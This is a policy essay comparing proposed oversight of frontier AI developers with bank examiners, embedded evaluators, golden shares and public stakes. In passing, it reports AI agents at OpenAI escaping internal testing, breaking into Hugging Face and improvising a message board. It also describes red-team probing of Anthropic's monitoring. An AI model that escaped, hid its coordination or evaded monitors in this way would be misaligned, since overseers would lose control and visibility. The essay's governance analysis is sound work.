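Examiners can put pressure on a bank in several ways. They usually rate it once a year, from 1 (best) to 5, on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can require it to get approval for new directors or senior managers. Examiners can also send a private written warning called a Matter Requiring Attention. This carries no immediate penalty, but a bank that ignores it risks a lower rating or a formal order. Formal orders can stop "unsafe or unsound" practices, remove officials and impose fines. The agencies also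 decide whether banks may merge, and Tarullo notes that a bank can become much more diligent about old complaints when it wants a merger approved.

| Tool | Power on the five-step scale | Who decides to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents and attending meetings | Observe | The examiners |
| Private warnings | Speak | The examiners |
| Ratings | Speak, with legal consequences | The examiners, with review by senior officials |
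| Approval of mergers, and of new managers at weak banks | Veto | The agency |
| Orders to stop a practice, remove an official or close the bank | Command | The agency |

Examiners have no vote on the bank's board. They know the bank better than any other officials do, but they can only observe and speak, and they have to persuade their superiors before anyone vetoes or orders anything. Most of what they tell a bank is not legally binding, but banks usually comply because they know what the agency could do next. Tarullo adds that examiners worry a bank might ignore them if it learns that their superiors no longer back them.

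### What changes when a bank weakens

Examiners have wide discretion over healthy banks, and in the 1980s they also had it over failing ones. During the savings and loan crisis, supervisors put off closing insolvent lenders while the losses grew. The economist Edward Kane argued that closing a lender would have made the supervisors look like failures and hurt their chances of a better-paid job later. He also blamed Congress, which had pressed them to wait.

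Congress then took away some of the discretion. Under prompt corrective action, the agencies sort banks into categories by how much capital they hold. When a bank falls into a lower category, its agency must take certain measures and may take others.

A similar rule for AI companies would need a measure equivalent to bank capital. Officials have no single figure that shows whether a developer has become less safe, and a poorly chosen one could falsely reassure them. An AI supervisor would therefore probably have more discretion in a crisis than a bank supervisor, and more room to delay.

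### Proposals to supervise AI developers

Peter Wills, writing for the research organisation GovAI, makes the main case for treating AI developers this way. He argues that fixed rules are poorly suited to frontier AI because the technology changes quickly and its worst risks are still speculative. Supervision would let a government learn about the companies and set up early warnings without imposing rigid rules too soon.

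Wills would start with a law banning certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more when something worried them, and observe internal meetings. They would learn about new capabilities before the public did and see how developers used AI in their own work. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. Wills writes that this would put "the public interest in-the-loop" when a company makes a risky decision. His supervisor could observe, speak, veto and command, and would come close to being a public representative without joining the board.

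Wills does not recommend supervision for every industry. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind his proposal, he sets three conditions for using it:

- No other kind of regulation can achieve the goal.
- The goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.
- Supervision could achieve the goal.

He concludes that frontier AI meets them. The first two are easier to accept for catastrophic harms than for ordinary accidents. The third depends on how well supervisors do the job, and Wills himself lists several ways they could do it badly. They could make arbitrary decisions, block useful innovations, leave companies unsure how to comply, or become too deferential to companies that pay far higher salaries. Their access to company secrets would also make them a target for hackers.

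A more specific version of the idea is dedicated continuous supervision, in which a team follows one company, gets to know its systems, habits and people, and keeps receiving information between inspections. Advocates argue that safety at an AI company can get worse too quickly for an annual visit to catch, and that a company can learn to meet predictable reporting requirements without becoming safer. They also expect the most serious risks to arise before a model's release, while the developer is using it for its own research. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, which supports that expectation.

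Supervision this intensive is expensive, so governments reserve it for a few industries, chiefly finance and nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. This would be manageable for AI because only a handful of American companies work at the frontier, and fees on those companies could cover the cost. The main weakness is that even a large team cannot read everything, so it has to rely on material that the company's staff have selected and summarised. Daily contact may also lead officials to see problems the way the company does. AI also lacks the agreed ways to measure risk that banking and nuclear power have. Advocates see this as a reason to prefer flexible supervisors over fixed rules, but it also makes a bad supervisor harder to spot.

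Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown made a related argument in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several papers that call for AI oversight to learn from industries with on-site reviews, and notes that none of them explains what embedded assessments at an AI company should involve in practice. Conti-Brown's earlier work suggests that such oversight would need penalties that supervisors could realistically use. According to Tarullo's summary of the history of bank supervision that Conti-Brown wrote with Sean Vanatta, early examiners got banks to behave by implicitly threatening to use the few powers they had. Those powers were often too drastic to use, since closing a bank also cut off credit to its customers. From the 1960s onwards, Congress added milder penalties that examiners could credibly threaten.

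### Private assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders now working inside the two companies are embedded assessors, who are independent, usually private evaluators with almost as much access as an employee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. It later worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. Apollo Research and Transluce, which both study how models misbehave, agreed to work inside OpenAI in November.

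| Arrangement | People and time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Covered only some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A small team for six days | Could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people, with no end date announced | Anthropic can remove some kinds of information from reports |
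| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Access limited to an agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from early December 2026 | Six weeks | OpenAI decides on extra access, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

The first visit was small but useful. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's employee tried to get past Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The investigation at OpenAI was harder because there was so much material that the investigators had to hand a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

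In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting assessors with ongoing access, citing bank supervisors as a precedent, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first standing arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was cut. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

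OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, and may tell the public about the limits on its work.

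Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. They will see a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, along with the models' raw reasoning and some internal tests. Transluce can ask for more and will report what OpenAI refuses. It says its access is not comparable to the "employee-level" access Altman had promised.

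In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presented the programme as a way of keeping a different promise, made under a voluntary White House accord. Mowshowitz found this plausible but thought it suggested that the company was backing away from Altman's stronger pledge.

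Whatever their access, all these assessors are private parties who are there at the company's invitation. They can observe and speak, but they have no authority to stop a test or a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison with banking because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges also questioned METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

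METR looks more independent financially. Anthropic does not pay it for the work, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its funders include individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could lose Anthropic's goodwill without running short of money. It would still lose its access, which it may value more. Gyges went further and wrote that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That is hard to reconcile with METR's discovery in March of previously unknown weaknesses and its right to publish without Anthropic's consent.

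Transluce can take its concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt a release and will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. The committee relies on the company's staff for information, so an assessor who reports to it directly could make it considerably more effective. But Transluce's six weeks cover tests of how models behave, while the July break-in was a failure to notice what agents were doing.

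The pilots also give some support to Wills's worry about security. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. A team that knows the inner workings of several rival developers would be a more attractive target.

Charnock and colleagues want these arrangements to become permanent and much broader. They recommend continuous assessment, with the same access as the company's own risk staff, a detailed public report at least quarterly, and a named executive who must respond to it. The assessors could not stop anything themselves. Serious concerns that the executive did not resolve would go to the board or a body like OpenAI's committee, and then to government if that failed too.

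### The record of bank examiners

Bank examiners have the legal authority that these assessors lack, so their record is the best available test of Wills's third condition. On the whole, research suggests that they make banks safer. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides from Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute, summarises some of this research. Supervisors usually identify troubled banks before they fail, and examinations make banks admit losses sooner. Earlier intervention lowers the cost of a failure to the deposit insurer, but it also makes credit harder to get. Examiners' ratings help predict trouble even after researchers account for public financial figures, and on-site work makes the ratings more informative. Tarullo cites a 2021 study of a natural experiment, which found that on-site examination made supervision more effective.

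Most of these researchers worked for the banking agencies, since few others can see the confidential ratings. But the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, co-hosted the conference, and those banks have no obvious reason to exaggerate their examiners' value.

Examiners may not always act on what they see. In 2009 the New York Fed commissioned David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Staff described colleagues who deferred to banks, were afraid to contradict their superiors and weakened their findings to reach consensus. Two years later the New York Fed placed an examiner, Carmen Segarra, at Goldman Sachs, then dismissed her after seven months. She alleged that she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed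 her lawsuit. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released excerpts in 2014. In one case her colleagues had serious private doubts about a Goldman deal but raised them only gently with the bank.

Neither source is neutral. Beim relied largely on what staff told him, and Segarra chose what to record. But both describe how examiners could have access to a bank and still hesitate to confront it.

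Silicon Valley Bank is the best-documented failure. It served technology start-ups and had quadrupled in size within a few years. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, against about 45 per cent across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. It had also dropped its protection against rising rates, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

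On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day.

The Federal Reserve published a review that April, and its Inspector General published another in September. Tarullo drew on both, and on internal documents that the Fed released. The supervisors had concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing its cash and had paid too little attention to how vulnerable it was to a run. When the bank's models gave worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices, and the supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. Tarullo writes that a "redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine". The rules on prompt corrective action did not help either, because they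 depend on capital, and the bank's reported capital was well above the minimum.

More access would probably not have saved the bank. Outside analysts knew about the losses on its bonds, and the supervisors had found some of the problems themselves but underestimated them. OpenAI's staff made a comparable mistake when they let the test continue after the June 2026 alert.

Tarullo warns against judging supervision by its failures alone. The public never hears about the banks that examiners rescued from their own mistakes, and hindsight makes reasonable decisions look foolish. He still expects serious failures to recur, even under leaders who believe in strict supervision.

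Tarullo gives several reasons, and he puts little weight on the common suspicion that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. He thinks banks would rather hire rigorous people, and he cites research suggesting that they recruit examiners for their expertise. He puts more weight on how the agencies manage their own staff. Senior officials cannot check most of what examiners do, so they set priorities, and the priorities turn into a checklist. Working through the list satisfies the boss, while neglecting it to pursue an unusual worry risks a reprimand now, in return for perhaps preventing a failure that may never happen. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this, and they have mostly told him that the career risk is more immediate. As a result, examiners can pester banks about minor items on the list and miss a serious danger that isn't on it.

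Politicians add to the pressure. In 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to limit risky lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many with heavy losses on such loans. Banks will complain about an examiner they consider too strict, but outsiders cannot see when an examiner is too lenient.

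That imbalance lets an agency's leaders weaken supervision without changing any rules. Since 2025 the Trump administration's appointees have told examiners to focus on material financial risks, and the Federal Reserve has announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30 per cent. Supporters expect less subjective judgement and a lighter burden on banks. But according to the slides, weak management often shows up before the financial figures get worse.

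An AI supervisor would probably face the same imbalance. A developer whose release was delayed by two months would complain to Congress and might warn that China was catching up, but nobody outside would know about a concern the supervisor had decided not to raise. A checklist would be especially risky in AI because many of the dangers are new. For example, a checklist probably wouldn't have included the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

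The bank record therefore only partly supports Wills's third condition. Examiners reduce risk on average, but they are less dependable at catching an unfamiliar danger in a fast-growing company that its investors admire, such as a frontier developer.

### Knowing the company before the crisis

Even an imperfect supervisor might be valuable in an emergency, because nobody can learn how a company works in a weekend. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessors to speed up the response to an incident, since they already know the systems and have agreed on their access. The six days at OpenAI support this, because METR and Redwood Research arrived after the break-in and could not see some of what they needed. A team that had settled its rights months earlier could have started with better access and would have had a better idea of what normal activity looked like.

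The staff who misread the June alert knew OpenAI's systems far better than any official would, so familiarity does not guarantee good judgement. A resident's advantage would be seeing more than one team's part of the problem. Someone assigned to follow the whole company might have connected the May sighting, the June alert and the July outage, if staff had mentioned all three.

Prior knowledge of a company could also help in a fight over its control. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, outsiders could not tell whether a dangerous technical advance had prompted the firing. A supervisor who had spent a year reading the company's research reports could probably have found out within a day and told the government whether it had reason to get involved. This seems to me the most promising use of a resident supervisor, because the supervisor would only need the power to observe and would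 not need better judgement than the company.

Banking offers limited evidence about sudden crises. The Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute slides warn that cutting experienced examiners leaves agencies less ready for the next crisis, but they also acknowledge that the research mostly covers trouble that built up slowly. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed two days after its announcement. Its supervisors had not acted in time despite years of contact with the bank, and regulators could close it so quickly because the law already allowed them to. By contrast, if METR's six employees at Anthropic saw a dangerous test running, they could warn the staff and later publish what had happened, but only Anthropic could stop the test.

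A government could give a resident supervisor the authority to order a halt, but the person with the most knowledge may also be the most reluctant to use that authority against people they see every day. The bank agencies deal with this by leaving formal orders to senior officials who work at a distance. That arrangement has drawbacks too. Tarullo reads the Inspector General's report as evidence that the Federal Reserve's leaders had made it harder for the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank to start formal action. A bank can sometimes survive months of internal review, but a review that long would have been too slow to stop OpenAI's agents, which were inside Hugging Face for only three days.

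## A government director or a golden share

A government could make its representative part of a company, which would bring them closer to the company's decisions than a bank examiner gets. One way is to appoint a director, who reads the board's papers and votes, and so knows a good deal about the company but can be outvoted. Another is a golden share, a special share that lets a government block listed corporate decisions whatever its economic stake, though the holder may know little about what happens between those decisions.

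### What a government director owes

Under American corporate law, directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, whoever appointed them. A government director therefore can't put the public first unless a statute or the company's charter allows it. Directors must also keep board business confidential. If a government director learned that a model had escaped, they could argue for shutting it down, but telling an official might breach their duty to the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to weigh the public's interest, but that doesn't settle whether they may share confidential information with the government.

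Congress tried government directors in 1962, when it created Comsat, a private company, to develop satellite communications. The president appointed three of the 15 directors with the Senate's consent, the telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. The first presidential appointees included the union leader George Meany and the chairman of General Motors. The law gave the three no separate duty, staff or veto, so they differed from the other directors only in how they were appointed. Congress also had the Federal Communications Commission regulate Comsat from outside, so it did not rely on the three directors to protect the public.

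The 2008 bank rescue used government directors more sparingly. The Treasury bought preferred shares in hundreds of banks, which normally carried no vote for directors. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could elect two directors. From 2010 it also asked some banks that were falling behind on dividends to let it send an observer to board meetings. It elected its first directors in July 2011, at First Banks in Missouri and Royal Bancshares of Pennsylvania. They were experienced business people, not government officials, and had the same duties as the rest of the board. The Treasury elected directors at only a small minority of the banks that had missed enough payments.

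Letting a government observer gain a vote is a useful idea for AI companies, but a power that takes effect only after 18 months of missed dividends would come too late in a fast emergency. The missed dividends also showed that the Treasury was losing out as an investor, not that the public was in danger. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out that Washington has usually meant its rescue stakes to be temporary, going back to the majority stake it took in the bank Continental Illinois in 1984. A public representative at an AI company would need to be in place before the crisis started.

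### Security directors at defence contractors

Foreign-owned defence contractors have directors who are much closer to public representatives. Before such a company can do classified work, it must satisfy the Defense Department that its owner cannot get at the secrets. Many do this through a special security agreement, which requires the company to appoint outside directors. These directors must be American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner. The department must approve them, and they must outnumber the owner's representatives. They and the cleared executives on the board form a security committee that oversees the protection of classified information and sensitive technology. The American arm of BAE Systems, a British company, works this way.

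A stricter version, the proxy agreement, gives most of the owner's voting power to a small group of approved Americans. The owner keeps a say over a few fundamental matters, such as selling the business.

These agreements deal with divided loyalty better than Comsat did. By signing, the foreign owner accepts in advance that its directors will sometimes put national security ahead of its wishes. The department can also withdraw the company's clearance, and with it the classified contracts. But the directors are private citizens paid by the company, and they have the narrow job of keeping certain information from a known party. Deciding whether an unfamiliar model is safe to test is much harder. Even the narrow job is hard to check from outside. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department could not be sure its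 oversight of these contractors was sufficient.

An AI company could copy the security committee fairly easily. A few approved directors with a written remit over dangerous tests and releases would know what they were there to protect. The company would also have agreed to this arrangement before anything went wrong.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Fortune (2025) traces the term "golden share" to Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling state-owned companies and wanted to keep a say in how they were run. Other European governments copied the idea. It was almost unknown in the United States until June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. A White House order allowed the purchase only if the companies signed a national security agreement. As part of the deal, U.S. Steel issued the government one preferred share that nobody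 can trade on the stock market, according to S&P Global.

The golden share in US Steel gives Donald Trump, by name, a veto over certain company decisions while he is president. According to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), these include closing or idling plants, moving jobs or production abroad, cutting the investment Nippon had promised, moving the headquarters and buying American competitors. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments would hold the veto. The share also lets the president appoint one director.

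The golden share was first tested within three months, when U.S. Steel said in September 2025 that it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share, and on 19 September the company reversed its decision. Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reported that the White House credited the threat, while the company would not discuss it. If the White House is right, the government got its way without formally using the veto.

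The episode blurs the distinction between a veto and a command, because forbidding a company to stop something is much the same as ordering it to continue. A veto's effect therefore depends a lot on how its list describes the decisions it covers. A golden share in OpenAI that covered only releases would have been useless in July 2026. If the list had included restarting a test after an unexplained failure, OpenAI would have needed consent before it resumed testing that month. Whoever held the share might still have consented if they knew no more than OpenAI's leaders did.

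Granite City was also easy to notice because the company announced its plans, whereas companies don't announce that a test is going badly. Trump partly closed this gap in November 2025. His *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) authorised William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the veto and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, to the board. Shapiro can now see board papers, and Kimmitt can block a listed decision. This is a sensible division of labour, although Shapiro is a director of the company that his employer monitors. It matters a great deal how freely he may pass on what he learns, but the government has not published the full agreement.

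### Public stakes in AI companies

The government also took a large financial stake in Intel in 2025, but it got hardly any say in the company, whereas a golden share provides a say without a meaningful financial stake. The government paid $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already awarded to the chipmaker, and Fortune (2025) reported that the deal made it Intel's largest shareholder. It received no board seat and no special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

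Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of ownership spread the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. In 2026 the administration and OpenAI have talked mostly about spreading the gains. In June Trump described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). In early July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5 per cent of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).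 The administration had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), published in late August.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have control over AI companies as well as money from them, and told reporters that it needs "the ability to stand up and say no". The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of every class of its equity. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and place as many representatives on each board as those votes could elect. In the Senate, Sanders promised "equal representation" on each board, according to GovInfo.

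The most important provision of the U.S. Senate bill for a crisis requires the representatives to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicts with the company's financial interests. Nobody could sue them for doing so, or challenge a board decision for advancing those goals. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* criticises this as immunity for what would traditionally be a breach of duty to shareholders. But such immunity is close to essential for public representatives. Without something like it, they would be in the same position as Comsat's directors.

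The drafting leaves several problems:

- The bill does not rank the five goals. A representative who wanted to stop a release could point to public safety, and one who wanted to allow it could point to solvency.
- Commissioners may not own shares in AI companies, or work for one for five years after leaving. The bill sets no such rules for the representatives they send to the boards.
- The bill does not say whether a representative may warn officials outside the company about a danger.
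- The commission may not use its votes in a way that coordinates competition between rival companies. The forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, since all the representatives would have the same goals. If someone did enforce it, the ban might stop representatives at several companies from voting together for a pause, which is when having them on every board would be most useful.

The bill also leaves unclear how the fund's half would work at a company with special shares. Read literally, it would give the fund a second share like the one through which Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, and the trust and the fund would deadlock unless they agreed.

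Another 2026 proposal, Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm*, would give outsiders more than half the seats on each frontier developer's board. The proposal, from Abdul El-Sayed's campaign in Michigan, calls this "Democratic Board Control" and cites Norway's seats on the board of the oil company Equinor. Equinor is a poor precedent because the Norwegian state owns most of the company but keeps ministers and civil servants off its board.

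Sanders's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A later version could still face the constitutional challenge that the Congressional Research Service considers possible.

| Arrangement | Board seats | Veto | Government's financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat | 3 of 15 | None | None |
| Rescued banks | 2, after six missed dividends | Limited to protecting its own shares | Preferred shares |
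| Special security agreement | Approved outsiders outnumber the owner's representatives | None, but the government can withdraw the clearance | None |
| U.S. Steel | 1 | Over listed decisions | One share of nominal value |
| Intel | None | None | About 10 per cent |
| Sanders's bill | As many as half the votes can elect | Half the votes can block many decisions | 50 per cent |

### An owner that is also a guardian

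The main objection to public ownership is that the government would profit from a release it might have to stop. American Action Forum's *AI* warns that owning shares gives a government a reason to increase the companies' returns.

The earlier model of a risky decision shows why a bigger stake doesn't help. The company gains *g* from going ahead and bears a share *s* of an expected harm *p* · *L*. Suppose the government owns a fraction *k* of the company and looks only at its investment. It then prefers to go ahead if

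*k* · *g* > *k* · *s* · *p* · *L*

The *k* cancels, so the government's test is the same as the company's. In the earlier example, the company gained $300 million, expected to lose $100 million, and left everyone together $400 million worse off. A government with half the shares would gain $150 million and expect to lose $50 million. With 5 per cent, it would gain $15 million and expect to lose $5 million. In both cases it would favour going ahead, as the company does.

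Governments also pay for disaster relief and answer to the voters who were harmed, so they have reasons for caution that a private investor lacks. But voters can see the financial loss from a delayed release more easily than an accident that the delay prevented. Sanders estimated that his fund would hold nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, less costs, so at that size the limit would be about $350 billion. If a run of delayed releases cut the companies' value by a tenth, the limit would fall by about $35 billion, or roughly $100 per American, and voters would notice the smaller payments.

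The US government already has a conflict of this kind. As Fortune reported in 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The government restricts such sales on national security grounds, so it now earns money from exports it might have to forbid. OpenAI's offer could create a similar conflict, because the officials who oversee the company would be working for one of its shareholders. That would be true even if Altman's motives were generous, though a speaker in CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that he might be trying to win over the government or secure contracts, whatever he says about sharing the gains.

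A golden share largely avoids the financial objection, because the government needs only one share of nominal value and gains almost nothing when the company's value rises. This suggests that anyone who mainly wants oversight should keep the veto separate from the investment. But a golden share does not remove political interests. The Granite City plant was in a steel town whose jobs mattered to the White House, and an official with a veto over AI releases might want to please a president who was keen to beat China.

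### Does history show that government stakes fail?

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that government ownership of technology companies reliably produces stagnation, cronyism and decline. It calls even a small stake a "golden share" and uses three European companies as examples, but none of them involves a share that carries only a veto.

The German government kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after privatising it in 1996, and R Street blames the stake for the company's reluctance to replace its copper network and for Germany's slow broadband. If R Street is right, the case supports the objection about owners quite well, because the state had a financial interest in a company that was resisting competition. But R Street does not separate the effect of the stake from other possible causes, such as Germany's telecoms rules or the size of the old network.

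Airbus is a mixed case, as R Street concedes. European governments set out to create a competitor to Boeing and succeeded, but when production of the A380 airliner ran more than two years late, they fought over which country would lose jobs. Airbus is therefore good evidence that politicians interfere but weak evidence of decline.

In 2015, the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15 to almost 20 per cent. It wanted double votes for long-term shareholders, including itself. It had no veto over a proposal to keep one vote per share, so it needed more shares to defeat it. The 5 per cent stake that OpenAI offered carries a similar risk, because a government could use ordinary shares to get more control.

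U.S. Steel is the best-fitting example, though R Street mentions only briefly that the government used its special share to keep an unprofitable plant open. The share existed partly to protect American steel plants, so this was hardly an abuse of its terms. It is harder to predict what a president would do with a vaguer list. R Street worries that officials would use a stake to influence AI models' answers, and this danger has no real counterpart in steel. Limiting the list to specific safety decisions would reduce the danger, but an official who can delay a release can still ask for something else in return for allowing it.

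Wilkins and Tucker argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. R Street picked its three examples to make a point, so they can't show what usually happens and leave that possibility open. Still, the examples show that governments with shares often pursue aims other than those they announced.

### How much one vote is worth

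U.S. Steel had seven directors in July 2025, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025). If a government director joins a board of seven and everyone votes, a proposal needs five votes out of eight. The new director can defeat it only when exactly four of the others support it. If each of the others were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, this would happen about 27 per cent of the time. But boards usually back their chief executive. If each director had a 90 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, the chance that exactly four of the seven did so would be

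35 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.023

or about 2 per cent. Real directors influence each other, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a single public vote matters mainly on boards that are already split.

Boards sometimes split in a crisis. If one of the four OpenAI directors who removed Altman in 2023 had changed sides, a public director would have cast the deciding vote. But the staff and Microsoft undid the board's decision within days, and one more director's vote would have made little difference to them. When Anthropic's board had a vacancy in October 2026, the chief executive held the tie-breaking vote, which a public director could have taken away.

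A vote would not have helped against the escaped agents of 2026, but directors also have a right to information. A director of a Delaware company can demand its internal records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, a stronger right than OpenAI's embedded assessors have. But a director who attends a few meetings a year would probably not have known to ask about a message board unless a resident supervisor had told them which records to demand.

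## Officials who convene the parties in a financial crisis

An official can also influence a company from outside its board, by gathering the parties whose cooperation the company needs and pressing them to agree. Central bankers and finance ministers have done this when a large financial firm was about to fail. Formally, a convener can only talk to the parties, but a banker who gets a call from the Treasury Secretary knows that the government has other powers, which makes the request harder to refuse.

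### Why everyone waits

Suppose a fund with ten creditors is about to collapse. Each creditor would lose $400 million, and a rescue would cost $2 billion. If all ten share the cost, each pays $200 million instead of losing $400 million. But a creditor that expects the other nine to pay does even better by staying out. Since all ten can reason this way, they may all wait until it is too late to save the fund.

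A convener can get the parties to commit together, each on the condition that enough others do too. They don't all have to agree. If two refuse, the other eight pay $250 million each, which is better than losing $400 million. If five refuse, the rest would have to pay $400 million each and would gain nothing from the rescue, so the convener has to keep refusals rare.

### Long-Term Capital Management, September 1998

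Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. It made large bets with borrowed money and lost $1.8 billion in August 1998 after Russia stopped paying its debts. The loss left it with $2.3 billion of capital supporting more than $125 billion of assets, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999). Its creditors knew it was in trouble, but none had offered a way to avoid a default. They were demanding as much collateral as they could get, which drained the fund's cash.

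McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave Congress a day-by-day account of what followed. On Friday 18 September he called senior bankers, who all brought up LTCM themselves. On Sunday a team from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund and found that its positions were much larger than market participants had thought. The fund could have defaulted as early as Wednesday.

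On Tuesday the New York Fed invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan to an early meeting. UBS joined them, and the four firms drafted a plan for the main creditors to take over the fund together. They presented it to a wider group that evening. On Wednesday morning another group of investors offered to buy the fund's portfolio, and McDonough suspended the talks to give that offer a chance. The offer lapsed at 12.30. The creditors met again soon after 1 p.m., and about five hours later 14 firms agreed to invest. They put in about $3.6 billion, an average of roughly $260 million each, for 90 per cent of the fund. Two firms refused but presumably still benefited from the calmer markets.

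The Federal Reserve had no regulatory authority over LTCM and put in no money. Its officials provided the room and explained the danger but stayed out of the discussion of terms. McDonough said they had pressured nobody. Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the same in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* (1998). Both men had a reason to play down their influence, because critics were calling the deal a bailout. The Fed also supervised some of the banks it had invited, though two firms still felt able to say no.

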